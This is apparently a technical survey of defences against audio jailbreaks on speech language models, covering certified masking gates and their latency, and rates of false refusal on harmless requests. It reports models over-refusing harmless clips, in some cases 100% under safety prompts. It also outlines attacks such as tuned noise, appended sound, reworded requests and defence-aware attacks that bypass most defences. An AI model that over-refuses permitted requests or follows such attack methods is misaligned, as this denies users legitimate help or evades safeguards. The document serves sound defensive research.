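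Judging 20 masked versions eight at a time takes three rounds, or about 310 milliseconds. The assistant then starts speaking after about 845 milliseconds, within the limit. Seven groups fit into one round. The 60 windows take eight rounds, which delays the start of speech to 1.36 seconds. With 220 masks the gate alone takes 2.9 seconds, and with 1,140 it takes nearly 15.

These delays are calculated, and a working system may be slower. In *Beyond Answering* (2026), an assistant made of separate recognition, language and speech models produced its first sound 344 milliseconds after the end of the query, and within about 600 milliseconds when serving 16 users. The 20-pass gate would still fit with one user, but not with 16.

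With the larger Plus model, the same 20 passes and the answer would take about 1.5 seconds in total. The assistant can shorten the wait by preparing its answer while the gate runs. The proof still holds as long as no part of the answer reaches the user and the model takes no outside action before the gate decides. With enough spare hardware, Plus would then start speaking after about 1.1 seconds.

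A phone or a smart speaker has much less computing power. *Moonshine v2* (2026) estimates that an encoder with 100 million parameters needs more than 250 milliseconds to process any recording longer than about 4.1 seconds on a chip that performs half a trillion operations per second. On such a chip, the encoder alone would take more than five seconds to make 20 passes over the running example.

### Smaller filters and shorter answers

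The proof works for any base model, so a developer can replace the speech model with a small filter. The certificate then depends on how often that filter flags the ablated versions, and a small filter may miss requests that a large one would catch. A filter built from small models may also still be slow. According to *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026), a common two-step filter takes 180 to 220 milliseconds to transcribe the speech and another 50 to 100 to classify the text.

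A small filter can also screen the versions so that a large one runs only on those the small filter flags. The proof still holds because the pair counts as one base model, but a version counts as flagged only if both filters flag it. Screening the whole recording first and running the gate only on suspicious clips would break the proof, because the attacker's sound would reach that first check and might cause it to skip the gate.

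The proof also holds if the developer reads only the first token of each reply, provided the same rule is used for certification and for live requests. In the *AURAL* tests, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B took 1.38 seconds on average to write a full reply and 0.05 seconds to reach the first token. If the model starts to comply and refuses a sentence later, the gate counts that version as harmless, which lowers the certified refusal rate.

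### Batching

Processing several versions together uses the hardware better, up to a point. *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) tested a speech recogniser with 1.7 billion parameters on two-minute recordings. The average wait for the first token rose only from 102 milliseconds for one recording to 224 for eight. Beyond eight, doubling the number of recordings roughly doubled the wait, because the processor was already busy. A gate also has to wait for its slowest version, and with eight recordings 5% of the waits exceeded 382 milliseconds. Short clips leave more of the processor free, which is why Parakeet gained so much from batches of 128.

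An exact proof requires the base model to give the same answer to the same version of the audio every time, and batching can prevent that. *Decode Early, Verify Late* (2026) compared Qwen3-ASR's transcripts under load with those from an offline run. All matched with one or eight simultaneous streams, but only 98.1% to 98.8% matched with 128. A different batch size can change the order in which a processor adds numbers, and the tiny rounding differences occasionally change a word.

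Chatterjee and colleagues' software depends more directly on the batch. It saves work by merging similar neighbouring frames, and its similarity threshold differs between large and small batches. A clip's transcript can therefore depend on how much other audio the processor is handling. A gate should use batches of a fixed size, switch off such shortcuts, and prevent the contents of one version from affecting the arithmetic for another, because some versions contain the altered segments.

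### Stopping early

A gate that refuses after a single alarm can stop at the first one, since later passes cannot cancel the refusal. This saves little in practice, because most requests are harmless and need all 20 passes. A majority vote can stop early whether the result is to refuse or to answer. With seven groups, four matching votes settle the outcome.

With sampling, the usual lower bound on p holds only if the developer chooses the number of passes in advance. A developer who recalculates the bound after every pass and stops once it is high enough to certify will issue too many false certificates. One remedy is to plan four checks and give each a quarter of the allowed error α. A certificate that needed about 370 unanimous passes then needs about 440, but a clip certified at an early check needs no further passes. Another is to use confidence sequences, whose bounds hold simultaneously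 after every pass, so the developer can check after each one. Delattre and colleagues suggest them for their own method but leave this to future work.

The live gate with 400 random selections can avoid more runs. Its certificate guarantees that the base model flags at least 10% of the versions of an altered clip, so the chance that 88 random versions in a row all go unflagged is below one in 10,000. The gate can accept a request after 88 runs without a flag and continue to 400 only if a version is flagged. Stopping early roughly doubles the chance of missing a certified attack, to about two in 10,000, but many harmless requests then need less than a quarter of the runs.

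If the gate checks only some of the masks, it may skip the one that hides the attack. When Kumar and colleagues tried this with suffixes, checking a random 30% of the shortened prompts caught more than 90% of the attacks they generated, in less than 0.03 seconds per prompt. They point out that this version has no certificate.

### What the gate can compute once

The gate must normally run the audio encoder again for every version, because attention inside the encoder spreads the altered sound to other segments. With 20 masks, the gate encodes 96 seconds of audio for a 4.8-second request. This encoding can take longer than running the language model. Park, Li and Qiu (2026), in *Audio Token Attention Is Predictable Before the Language Model Runs*, found that the encoder of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B took 1.9 to 2.6 times as long as the language model's first pass over the full audio. In Qwen3-Omni, which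 has a much larger language model, the encoder took only about a fifth as long as that pass on a 40-minute recording.

The written instruction is easier to reuse. In these language models, the internal results for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the instruction comes before the audio, the gate can compute its results once and store them for every version, but if it comes after, the gate has to recompute them each time. Cheng and colleagues use such a cache for the fixed parts of their text prompts. With a 300-token safety policy followed by 60 audio tokens, a cache would let the language model skip five-sixths of its input for every version after the first.

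Park, Li and Qiu's method saves time by discarding audio tokens that the language model is unlikely to attend to. A gate could do this without invalidating the proof if it chose the tokens separately for each version, after hiding the sound. But the encoder still has to process all the audio, so on five-minute recordings the combined time for the encoder and first pass fell by only about a fifth.

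More results can be reused if the encoder also attends only backwards, because two versions then share all their results up to the point where the first mask begins. For the 20 masks, this cuts the encoder's work by nearly half. The gate can also update all 20 versions as the user speaks, which leaves little to do when the user finishes.

Encoding blocks separately saves the most computation. For the gate that hides half the clip, the encoder could process six blocks of ten segments once each, and the language model could then judge all 20 combinations of three blocks. The encoder would process 4.8 seconds of audio instead of 96. The proof would still hold, but the encoder could no longer use context from other blocks.

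## What ordinary users lose

A gate that hides parts of a recording can refuse harmless requests, and it can miss harmful ones because too little speech remains. If the model also had to answer from the incomplete recording, its answers would get worse. A separate gate avoids this loss because the model answers every accepted request from the full recording.

Harmful requests that the gate misses lower the certified refusal rate, but they do not make the system less safe than it was without the gate, because the model can still refuse them. The gate can only add refusals, and some of those may be of harmless requests. If a model alone refuses 17% of harmless requests, as the open models in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* did, and the gate refuses 2%, the system refuses between 17% and 19%, depending on how many requests both would refuse.

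### Answering from an incomplete recording

Tests in *AnchorPrompt* indicate how much a defence without a separate gate would reduce accuracy for ordinary users. The researchers silenced randomly chosen 100-millisecond chunks of recordings, then asked speech models multiple-choice questions about the recordings. The table gives Qwen3-Omni's accuracy, with the results for 40% and 60% silence pooled.

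| Test | Subject | Full recording | 40% or 60% silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAKURA | Speaker's gender, emotion and language; animal sounds | 73.0% | 63.3% |
| MMAU | Expert questions on speech, sound and music | 74.8% | 63.8% |
| MMAR | Several steps of reasoning about mixed sounds | 62.0% | 44.8% |

*Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (Mousavi, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3 as stable under the same kind of masking until more than 60% of the recording is silent. That seems generous, since Qwen2.5-Omni lost 7 to 14 points in the pooled *AnchorPrompt* results. Many of these questions are also easier to answer from fragments than a spoken request would be, because a speaker's gender, for example, is audible throughout a clip, while each word of a request usually occurs only once.

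For text, Cheng and colleagues report accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Llama-3-8B scored 34.2% with 10% of the tokens kept, 65.8% with 50% and 67.9% with 70%. Guessing among four options would give 25%. These figures are only a rough indication. Accuracy is surprisingly only 2.5 points lower with half of the tokens hidden than with a tenth hidden. They also report a "benign accuracy" of 94.1% with 70% of the tokens kept, although they define benign accuracy as accuracy on MMLU, which was 67.9% at that setting.

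### How much speech people and machines can do without

The gate still has to judge incomplete speech. Miller and Licklider showed in *The intelligibility of interrupted speech* (1950) that how well people understand such speech depends on how often it is interrupted as well as on how much of it remains. *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition* (2022) notes that listeners still do well when the interruptions last between 10 and 100 milliseconds, even if they remove a substantial part of the speech.

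An 80-millisecond segment falls within that range, so a listener could probably follow a recording with every other segment silenced. But a gate that keeps 30 of 60 segments at random also creates longer gaps. On average, every five versions contain about four gaps of 400 milliseconds or more, which is long enough to remove a whole word.

Intelligibility also depends on which pieces remain. *Recognition Performance of Interrupted Monosyllabic Words* describes an experiment that cut words into 50-millisecond pieces and put alternate pieces into separate recordings. Young listeners recognised 86% of the words from the half that included the start of the word, but only 68% from the other half. They must therefore have recognised between 54% and 68% of the words from each half on its own. A gate that refuses on one alarm faces the same difficulty, because its filter has to flag even the least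 intelligible version of a harmful request.

Srinivasan, O'Neill and Patro (2026), in *Effects of Stimulus Complexity on the Phonemic Restoration Effect*, removed half of the speech from five collections of recordings, in gaps of 250 or 167 milliseconds, and tested 25 young adults on them. Filling the gaps with noise made the speech easier to understand in all five collections. Listeners found open-ended sentences harder to follow than phrases built from a short list of words, and the noise helped more with the open-ended sentences, which are more like requests to a voice assistant.

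A gate could use noise in the same way, but it would need to fix the noise at a set loudness. The experiment set the noise 5 decibels above the missing speech, and an attacker could change that level by altering the hidden segments. It is also unclear whether noise would help a speech model as it helps people.

Speech recognisers do poorly when the gaps are long. Wang and Zhang (*AnomaSense*, 2026) wanted to make speech unrecognisable to protect the privacy of smartwatch wearers. They trained a recogniser on masked speech and tested it on speech masked in the same way.

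| Sound removed | Words wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 15.5% |
| 50%, in an unbroken stretch | 69.4% |
| 80%, in an unbroken stretch | 79.6% |
| 90%, as individual samples | 39.0% |
| 97%, as individual samples | 48.5% |

The test included only four people, reading aloud in quiet rooms. With half of the sound gone, many errors were unavoidable, but an error rate near 70% suggests that the recogniser also got some of the remaining words wrong.

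Removing individual samples did much less damage, but it would be useless for a certificate because almost every version would still contain some samples from a 240-millisecond alteration.

### Words that models fill in

A speech recogniser can sometimes transcribe a word that has been silenced in the audio. In *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*, Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026) silenced one word or short phrase in each of almost 9,000 utterances and measured how much this lowered the probability that each of six models assigned to the correct words.

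Depending on the model, 33% to 49% of correctly transcribed single words relied only weakly on their own sound, meaning that silencing them reduced their probability by at most half. Across the models and collections, recognisers still transcribed 69% to 96% of such words and phrases with their audio silenced, but only 2.5% to 17% of the others.

The word that makes a request harmful probably belongs to the second group in most cases. In "how do I build a … at home", the rest of the sentence does little to identify the missing word. Cheng and colleagues' results for text are consistent with this. With 70% of the tokens kept, they report certificates against five altered tokens for 88.1% of prompts about self-harm but only 65.1% of those about chemical synthesis. They suggest that hiding technical keywords makes the intent harder to detect. The certificates are invalid, but the same formula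 produced both figures, so the comparison still suggests that the model flagged chemical requests less consistently.

When a model guesses a word, it may choose a harmless one because most people who ask similar questions mean no harm. This would reduce false refusals, but it would also make it harder to certify that the model refuses harmful requests.

Some correct guesses may come from familiarity with the test. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* silenced numbers in recordings from a public benchmark. Where the rest of the sentence gave little help, Cohere's recogniser still produced the right number 36% of the time, compared with 7% for Qwen3's. A gate tested on well-known harmful prompts might likewise do better on them than on new ones. Its certificates for the test recordings would remain valid, but the certified refusal rate would be a poor guide to other requests.

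Models also invent speech. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports that Whisper often produces a plausible sentence when the audio contains no speech. *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound* (2025) also describes text added in silent regions and after the end of a recording, although Whisper added nothing after the end in the paper's main trial. If a gate transcribes each version before judging it, invented words could cause a false alarm or make a harmful request look innocent. The proof still holds because the invented words depend only on the retained audio.

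In the *AnchorPrompt* tests with completely silent recordings, Audio Flamingo 3 picked an answer to every question, Qwen2.5-Omni answered between 36% and 73% of them, and Qwen3-Omni answered between 17% and 39%. A base model that did the same would give a verdict on versions where it should abstain.

### One harmless question under several masks

Suppose a user asks, "Which cleaning products should I never mix because they make toxic gas?" If each of the twelve words takes five segments, the question fills the 60-segment clip. The table shows some of the versions that different gates would judge.

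| What the gate does | What remains |
|---|---|
| Hides most of "cleaning" | which … products should I never mix because they make toxic gas |
| Hides most of "never" | which cleaning products should I … mix because they make toxic gas |
| Hides three of six blocks | … products should … mix because … toxic gas |
| Keeps a window of 12 segments | … make toxic … |

The first version is still a safety question, but the second sounds like a request for a recipe. If the gate refuses whenever a single version raises an alarm, the second version is enough to trigger a refusal.

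A gate that hides half the clip in blocks checks 20 versions of it. Three of them lack "never" but contain "mix because" and "toxic gas", so this gate would probably refuse too. A majority vote over windows would almost certainly let the question through, because only three of the 60 windows contain all of "make toxic". With a threshold of six windows, the result would depend on how the base model classified windows that contain only parts of those words.

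If a gate keeps 30 random segments and refuses when it flags 10% of the versions, the outcome depends on how well the base model recognises fragments. All five segments of "never" are missing from 2.6% of the versions, so the question passes if the model can recognise the word from a single 80-millisecond fragment. At least four are missing from 17.7%, so the gate refuses if the model needs two fragments and flags every version in which it misses the word.

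A developer who tests only random masks can easily miss these differences. *Pardon?* (2026), a test of conversational repair in speech models, instead locates each word in the recording, then silences either the words needed to answer a question or other words. A developer could do the same with words such as "never" and "cleaning" and compare how often the gate refuses.

The gate could also soften a wrongful refusal with a prompt to rephrase the question. The certificate would still hold, because the model would not answer the original request. A rephrased question such as "Which cleaning products are dangerous together?" might then pass the gate.

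### Training on incomplete recordings

Training can help a base model judge incomplete audio better. *AnchorPrompt* leaves the speech model unchanged and trains eight vectors inserted between the audio and the question. The training set had 1,200 questions, with noise, silence or misleading statements added to some versions. The target answer was usually the model's own answer to the clean recording, but it was "cannot determine" for completely silent or extremely noisy recordings.

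After training, masking 40% or 60% of the recording lowered Qwen3-Omni's score by 9.6 points on MMAR instead of 17.2, and by 4.4 on MMAU instead of 11.0. The improvement was smaller for Audio Flamingo 3, whose loss on MMAR fell from 7.2 points to 5.3. Qwen3-Omni also began declining almost all questions about silent recordings. It declined no questions about clean recordings, compared with 7% to 13% without training.

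A written instruction to rely only on audible evidence worked much less well. With it, Qwen2.5-Omni declined 33.4% of clean MMAR questions, up from 14.4%.

A safety filter would need different training targets, however. *AnchorPrompt* uses the answer to the clean recording as its training target even when 80% of the sound is missing. When the masks hide the evidence for that answer, this teaches the model to guess. Cheng and colleagues train their text model to give the whole prompt's label when it receives only some of the tokens. This would teach a speech filter to flag harmless fragments, as would giving each window the whole request's label. Labelling each version by what remains would avoid this, with a third label for versions that contain too little evidence.

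Training also has limits. Wang and Zhang's recogniser was trained on long gaps and still got most words wrong. No one appears to have trained a speech filter on masked versions of both harmful and harmless requests and reported how often it misjudged each.

### How often speech models already refuse harmless requests

A knowledge test such as MMLU cannot measure this loss, because few of its questions resemble a harmful request. A gate could refuse every question about household chemicals and the score would barely drop.

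*SARSteer* demonstrates this directly by pairing harmful spoken requests with similarly worded harmless ones, such as "How can I make a fake bank statement?" and "How can I obtain an official bank statement?" It tests Qwen2-Audio with two written safety instructions, AdaShield and FSD, both borrowed from work on vision models.

| Instruction | Harmful requests refused | Similar harmless requests refused | General audio questions refused | General score out of 10 |
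|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 21.6% | 1.2% | 7.43 |
| AdaShield | 75.6% | 36.0% | 2.8% | 7.39 |
| FSD | 90.0% | 63.6% | 2.6% | 7.31 |

The general benchmark shows almost no damage. On the paired requests, FSD tripled the false refusal rate.

*AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) may be the largest test of false refusals on speech so far. It combines harmful-sounding speech with background sounds that make it innocent. The researchers made 500 clips on subjects such as cooking, sport and emergencies, then varied the speaker's gender, emotion and speed to get 3,000. In a sample checked by people, 92.0% of the spoken parts seemed harmful on their own, while 95.3% of the full clips seemed harmless.

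The twelve models tested refused between 17.8% and 66.2% of the harmless clips on average. Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8%, Gemini 3 Flash 43.8% and GPT-Audio 42.8%. All twelve refused less often when they also received a written description of the background, which suggests that they had made too little use of the sound. A system prompt that stressed safety raised refusals for most models, in some cases to 100%. A gate built by instructing a speech model to look for harm may therefore block harmless clips too.

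Asking the model to reason about the whole scene first reduced false refusals from 43.0% to 18.0% for GPT-Audio and from 43.2% to 20.6% for MiMo-V2-Omni. A gate that saves time by reading only the first token of each reply cannot use this method. Attackers could also exploit a model that takes the background into account by adding kitchen noise to a harmful request. A certificate for a few altered segments does not cover noise throughout the clip.

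Yang and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases, so false refusals should be much rarer in ordinary use, but they could still affect many people. If 1% of a million harmless requests a day were as difficult as those cases, and a gate refused half of those difficult requests, it would wrongly refuse 5,000 harmless requests every day.

The rates above come from a single pass over each complete recording, and no one appears to have run these tests on masked recordings. A gate that refuses if any one pass raises an alarm gives each harmless request many more chances to be wrongly refused.

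### Figures that belong together

A developer should report the certified refusal rate, the false refusal rate and the set of alterations together, for the same gate with the same settings. Otherwise the certificates could come from a low threshold and the false refusal rate from a high one. For example, a developer might report that a gate's refusals are certified for 70% of harmful recordings against any change to three consecutive 80-millisecond segments, and that the gate also refuses 2% of ordinary harmless requests and 30% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

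A score that combines results on harmful and harmless requests can hide an increase in refusals of harmless ones. *SARSteer* uses a balanced refusal rate, which averages the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests accepted. AdaShield changed Qwen2-Audio's score only from 70.2% to 69.8%, but it raised the share of harmless requests refused from 21.6% to 36.0%.

To show with 95% confidence that the false refusal rate is below 1%, a developer needs about 300 randomly chosen harmless requests with no refusals, or about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. These requests should come from the gate's expected users, and the developer should separately test harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The developer should also report how many refusals the gate added, since the model would have refused some of those requests anyway.

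## Attacks outside the guarantee, and defences without one

A certificate for three altered segments covers any sound in those segments, but not a recording in which all sixty segments have changed slightly. In *SPIRIT*, Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) tested changes of that kind on 246 harmful requests in synthetic voices. When they added faint noise tuned to the model under attack throughout each clip, Qwen2-Audio complied with 79% of the requests and LLaMA-Omni with 92%. Neither model complied with any of the original recordings. Random noise had no effect, even at about twice the permitted amplitude, so testing with random noise alone would have missed the vulnerability.

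Gaussian smoothing covers changes to the whole clip, but at a noise level that recognisers tolerate, it covers only changes at least 48.8 dB below the speech. Alexos, Peri and colleagues report in *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats* that the perturbations in their attacks are more than 50 dB below the speech, just inside that limit. That figure probably describes only their weaker attacks. If the waveform runs from −1 to 1, a single step of their strongest attack changes every sample by 0.001, which is about 34 dB below speech with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.05.

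### Another recording of the same request

Rewording a request changes nearly every segment of the recording, so no segment certificate covers it. In *ALMGuard*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025) took 145 persuasive rewordings from earlier work on text models and converted them to speech. Qwen2.5-Omni complied with 78% of them, although no one had manipulated the sound.

The certificate also doesn't cover a new voice, accent or tone, but these changes may affect the model less. *SARSteer* tests Qwen2-Audio on 200 harmful recordings, three-quarters of them with a changed accent, extra volume or laughter. The model gave harmful answers to only three, two of which included laughter. The requests came from a well-known collection that the model nearly always refuses, so the result may not hold for less familiar requests.

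A gate that judges one recording at a time can also miss a request that a user spreads over several turns. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) cites work in which multi-turn manipulation raised the attack success rate by up to 32 percentage points. A gate could judge all the user's turns together as one long recording, but it should leave out the assistant's earlier replies. The assistant produced those replies from the full audio, so they could carry the attacker's influence into versions where the gate hides the altered segments.

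No certificate helps with harmful requests that the base model fails to recognise, but safety training can. In the larger of Alexos and colleagues' two models, it reduced the rate of unsafe answers to unaltered harmful questions from 41% to 3%.

### Why a developer might do without a proof

A gate that stops one kind of attack may only divert attackers to another. Of the six attacks that Jin and colleagues tested, two add sound before or after the request, one adds faint noise throughout, and three change the wording or the context. None works by replacing a few segments. AdvWave adds 2.76 seconds of sound, or about 35 segments, to the end of the request. Erase-and-check could certify a refusal against any ending of that length with 36 passes, but the attacker could then reword the request.

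A defence without a certificate can reduce the success of several kinds of attack at once, often with a single pass. It also avoids the worst-case assumption that every version containing an altered segment counts against refusal. That assumption is necessary for a proof, but it may be far too pessimistic about the attacks people actually use.

Djanibekov and colleagues find the neurons whose activity differs most between an attacked recording and a clean version of it, then replace those neurons' activity with the clean values. When they did this for 5% of the neurons they considered in Qwen2-Audio's language model, the share of attacks that failed rose from 20.5% to 96.3%. Answers to ordinary audio questions scored 6.80 out of 10, about the same as 6.77 without the defence. A plain noise filter stopped 99.2% of the attacks but lowered the score to 6.28.

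The two figures for the overwriting method come from different set-ups. Djanibekov and colleagues counted failed attacks using the original recording as the clean version, which a live system would not have, but scored ordinary answers using a noise-filtered copy. Their count of failed attacks also includes meaningless replies. Another variant, which adds a constant to neurons in the audio encoder, stopped 100% of attacks by this count, but the model then got 86% of the words wrong when transcribing ordinary speech.

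Jin and colleagues add one fixed signal to the spectrogram of every recording. They tuned it on 50 harmful recordings under three attacks so that the model would answer with a standard refusal. For most models the signal changes only 48 of 128 frequency bands, chosen because they affect refusals strongly and transcription weakly. Across four models, AdvWave's average success rate fell from 53.5% to 4.6%, but that of persuasive rewordings fell only from 41.2% to 36.0%. Qwen2-Audio's transcription error rate rose from 6.9% to 8.7%. Qwen2.5-Omni needed the signal in all 128 bands, and its score for ordinary answers dropped from 7.26 to 6.02.

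SARSteer changes the model's internal activity instead of its input. It runs the model on 100 harmful recordings, with and without the written sentence "I cannot assist with that", and averages the difference in activity. It then removes the part of this difference that overlaps with the main patterns of activity for harmless requests, and adds a tenth of the remainder to the model's activity while it answers. On one set of spoken requests, the share of harmful answers from Qwen2-Audio fell from 51.6% to 10.8%. The share fell less on newer models, from 42.0% to 31.2% for Qwen2.5-Omni and from 7.2% to 5.2% for Qwen3-Omni. Preparing the defence for Qwen2-Audio took 266 seconds.

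Alexos and colleagues retrained the model itself. In every second round of training, they altered recordings of harmful questions to make the current model comply, then trained it to refuse the altered recordings. The other rounds used ordinary questions to keep the model helpful. They used only four hours of harmful speech, alongside 150 hours of ordinary questions. Under their strongest attack, the larger model gave safe answers to 71.2% of harmful questions, compared with 48.5% after ordinary safety training and 12.1% without either kind of training.

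The test had only 66 questions, and the language model that judged the answers flagged 65% of those that people considered unsafe. If it missed the same share in the main test and flagged no safe answers, the true share of safe answers would be about 56%.

| Defence | Harmful answers without it | With it | Extra work per request | Tested against attackers who knew the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
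| Overwriting neurons, Qwen2-Audio | 79.5% | 3.7% | about twice the original computation | no |
| Fixed signal, LLaMA-Omni under AdvWave | 78.1% | 2.9% | very little | yes, about 66% succeeded |
| Steering, Qwen2-Audio without an attack | 51.6% | 10.8% | very little | not clearly |
| Adversarial training, larger model | 87.9% | 28.8% | none | yes, 28.8% is that result |

### When the attacker knows the defence

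The fixed signal gave much less protection against an attacker who knew about it. When Jin and colleagues reran AdvWave against LLaMA-Omni with the signal in place while they tuned the attack, its success rate rose from 2.9% to about 66%, not far below the 78.1% for the undefended model. The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time against each of the five other defences in that test. One of them was random noise, which had held the ordinary attack to 54.8%.

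Alexos and colleagues attacked their trained model directly, with full access to its parameters. Their result therefore covers an attacker who knows the defence, but only one who uses the same kind of attack as in training. For most models, the attack stopped improving after about 100 steps, which suggests it had reached its limit, but a different attack might still do better.

Djanibekov and colleagues created their attacks using the undefended models. They argue that a defence that withstands an attacker with full access to the model will also withstand weaker attackers. But their attacker never had access to the defence, so the test leaves out a stronger attacker who has access to both the model and the defence.

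The evidence for SARSteer is also weak on this point. The SARSteer paper calls two of its attacks adaptive but does not say that either one targeted the steered model. Its optimised perturbation got harmful answers from undefended Qwen2-Audio less than half as often as plain recordings did, so testing SARSteer against it gives little evidence of how well the defence would hold.

These results fit the broader findings of *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which no defence held up against attacks adapted to it. Stopping most older attacks is still useful, because many people will only copy a published method, but it does not show how well a defence will withstand an attack designed for it.

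### Guarantees that assume something about the attack

Some defences for text come with a mathematical guarantee that holds only under an assumption about the attack. SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues introduced in 2023, randomly changes some characters in several copies of a prompt, runs the model on each copy, and follows the majority. Its guarantee assumes that a jailbreak always fails once at least k characters of the attacker's text have changed. The chance that a copy has enough changes can then be calculated by counting.

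Without that assumption, the counting argument from randomized ablation would give no certificate here, because a defence that changes 10% of the characters leaves any one of the attacker's characters intact in 90% of the copies.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna, two open language models. Attacks succeeded less often as more characters changed, but the success rate did not drop to zero. For one attack on Llama 2 with scattered changes, their fitted curve levels off at 1.3%. They therefore assume only that a jailbreak fails with probability at least 1 − ε once k characters have changed.

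In the worked example, the attacker wrote 100 characters of a 240-character prompt, and the defence changes 24 characters at random in each copy. The example assumes that changing at least six of the attacker's characters makes the attack fail with probability at least 0.95 (k = 6, ε = 0.05). At least six changes fall in the attacker's text 97.8% of the time, so each copy is safe with probability at least 0.978 × 0.95, or 0.929. If a tie counts as safe, as it does in the example's formula, two copies give a 99.5% chance of a safe outcome.

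The weaker assumption is more realistic, but ε is estimated from an average over many jailbreaks, and the guarantee requires the assumption to hold for each one. Suppose 95% of jailbreaks always fail after six changes and 5% always succeed. The average success rate is then 5%, but no number of copies will stop the jailbreaks that always succeed. More copies can also help the attacker. A jailbreak that works on 60% of the changed copies wins a vote over ten copies 63% of the time, and over 100 copies about 97% of the time.

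Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, add a step that rewrites each damaged copy as normal text before the model answers. They prove that a vote over N copies ends in refusal with probability at least 1 − ε if each copy does so with probability at least

1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N).

Here ε is the chance that the whole vote fails. For ten copies and ε = 0.05, each copy must lead to a refusal at least 88.7% of the time. This is a standard result about voting, and it does not show that any particular jailbreak meets the condition.

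Lin and colleagues also try to show that the condition holds when the defence changes enough of the prompt. They rely on a Lipschitz constant, which limits how quickly the refusal rate can change as the defence changes more text. But their argument requires the refusal rate to rise by at least a certain amount, and a Lipschitz constant does not guarantee any rise.

A certificate based on randomized ablation relies on measurements on the unaltered harmful recording. The guarantees for SmoothLLM and its successor instead rely on how the attacked prompt behaves after random changes. The developer can measure that only for known attacks, and a new attacker can look for a prompt that behaves differently.

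Jin and colleagues offer another kind of guarantee for their fixed signal, an upper bound on the average loss over future attacks. The loss measures how far the model is from giving the standard refusal. The bound assumes that future attacks come from the same distribution as the training attacks, but an attacker who knows the defence will choose a different kind. It also requires a signal chosen independently of the training recordings, but Jin and colleagues tuned theirs on those recordings.

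Lin and colleagues tested an attacker who could query the defended system and reword the request based on its answers. The table shows their results for Vicuna with the better of two versions of their defence. The last column is the share of harmless prompts for which the answer followed all the instructions.

| Defence | Rewording attack made without the defence | Attack adapted to the defence | Harmless instructions followed |
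|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | not applicable | 38.1% |
| SmoothLLM | 52% | 60% | 19.8% |
| Disrupt-and-rectify | 20% | 22% | 36.7% |
| Erase-and-check | 6% | 12% | 19.3% |

Erase-and-check stopped the most attacks, even though its certificate does not cover rewording. It also halved the share of harmless instructions that Vicuna followed. If accepted prompts reached the model unchanged, as in the original method, erase-and-check must have refused about half of the harmless prompts that Vicuna would otherwise have answered correctly. That is far more than in Kumar and colleagues' tests, where it accepted nearly all safe prompts. The attacks may therefore have failed partly because erase-and-check tended to refuse prompts in general.

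### Adding an uncertified defence to a certified gate

A developer can use both kinds of defence together, as Alexos and colleagues suggest. The simplest way is to put the uncertified defence in the model that answers requests the gate has accepted. A steered or retrained model may then refuse rewordings that get past the gate. The proof still holds because the gate's decisions don't change.

A second filter can also run beside the gate, provided that it can only add refusals. If the system refuses whenever either one does, every certified refusal still holds, however badly the second filter performs. The proof fails if the filter can override the gate, for example to allow harmless requests that the gate has refused. An attacker would then only have to make the uncertified filter classify a harmful request as harmless.

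An uncertified defence inside the gate's base model can strengthen the certificates. Retraining changes the base model's parameters once, and steering adds the same numbers for every recording, so two versions with the same retained audio still produce the same verdict. The developer has to recompute the certificates with the modified model, which may flag more of the versions. But a model trained to resist faint noise may still do poorly when parts of the speech are missing, so the certificates may not improve.

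The gate can also use Jin and colleagues' signal safely if it adds the signal after hiding the segments, because the signal is the same for every request. Overwriting neurons takes more care, because the replacement values come from a noise-filtered copy of the audio. The gate would have to filter each version separately after hiding the segments to keep hidden sound out of those values. Djanibekov and colleagues report that their method triples the computation, so a gate with 20 masks would need about as much as 60 ordinary passes.

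The second defence may also add false refusals. On Qwen3-Omni, SARSteer raised the refusal rate for harmless requests worded like harmful ones only from 1.0% to 1.6%.
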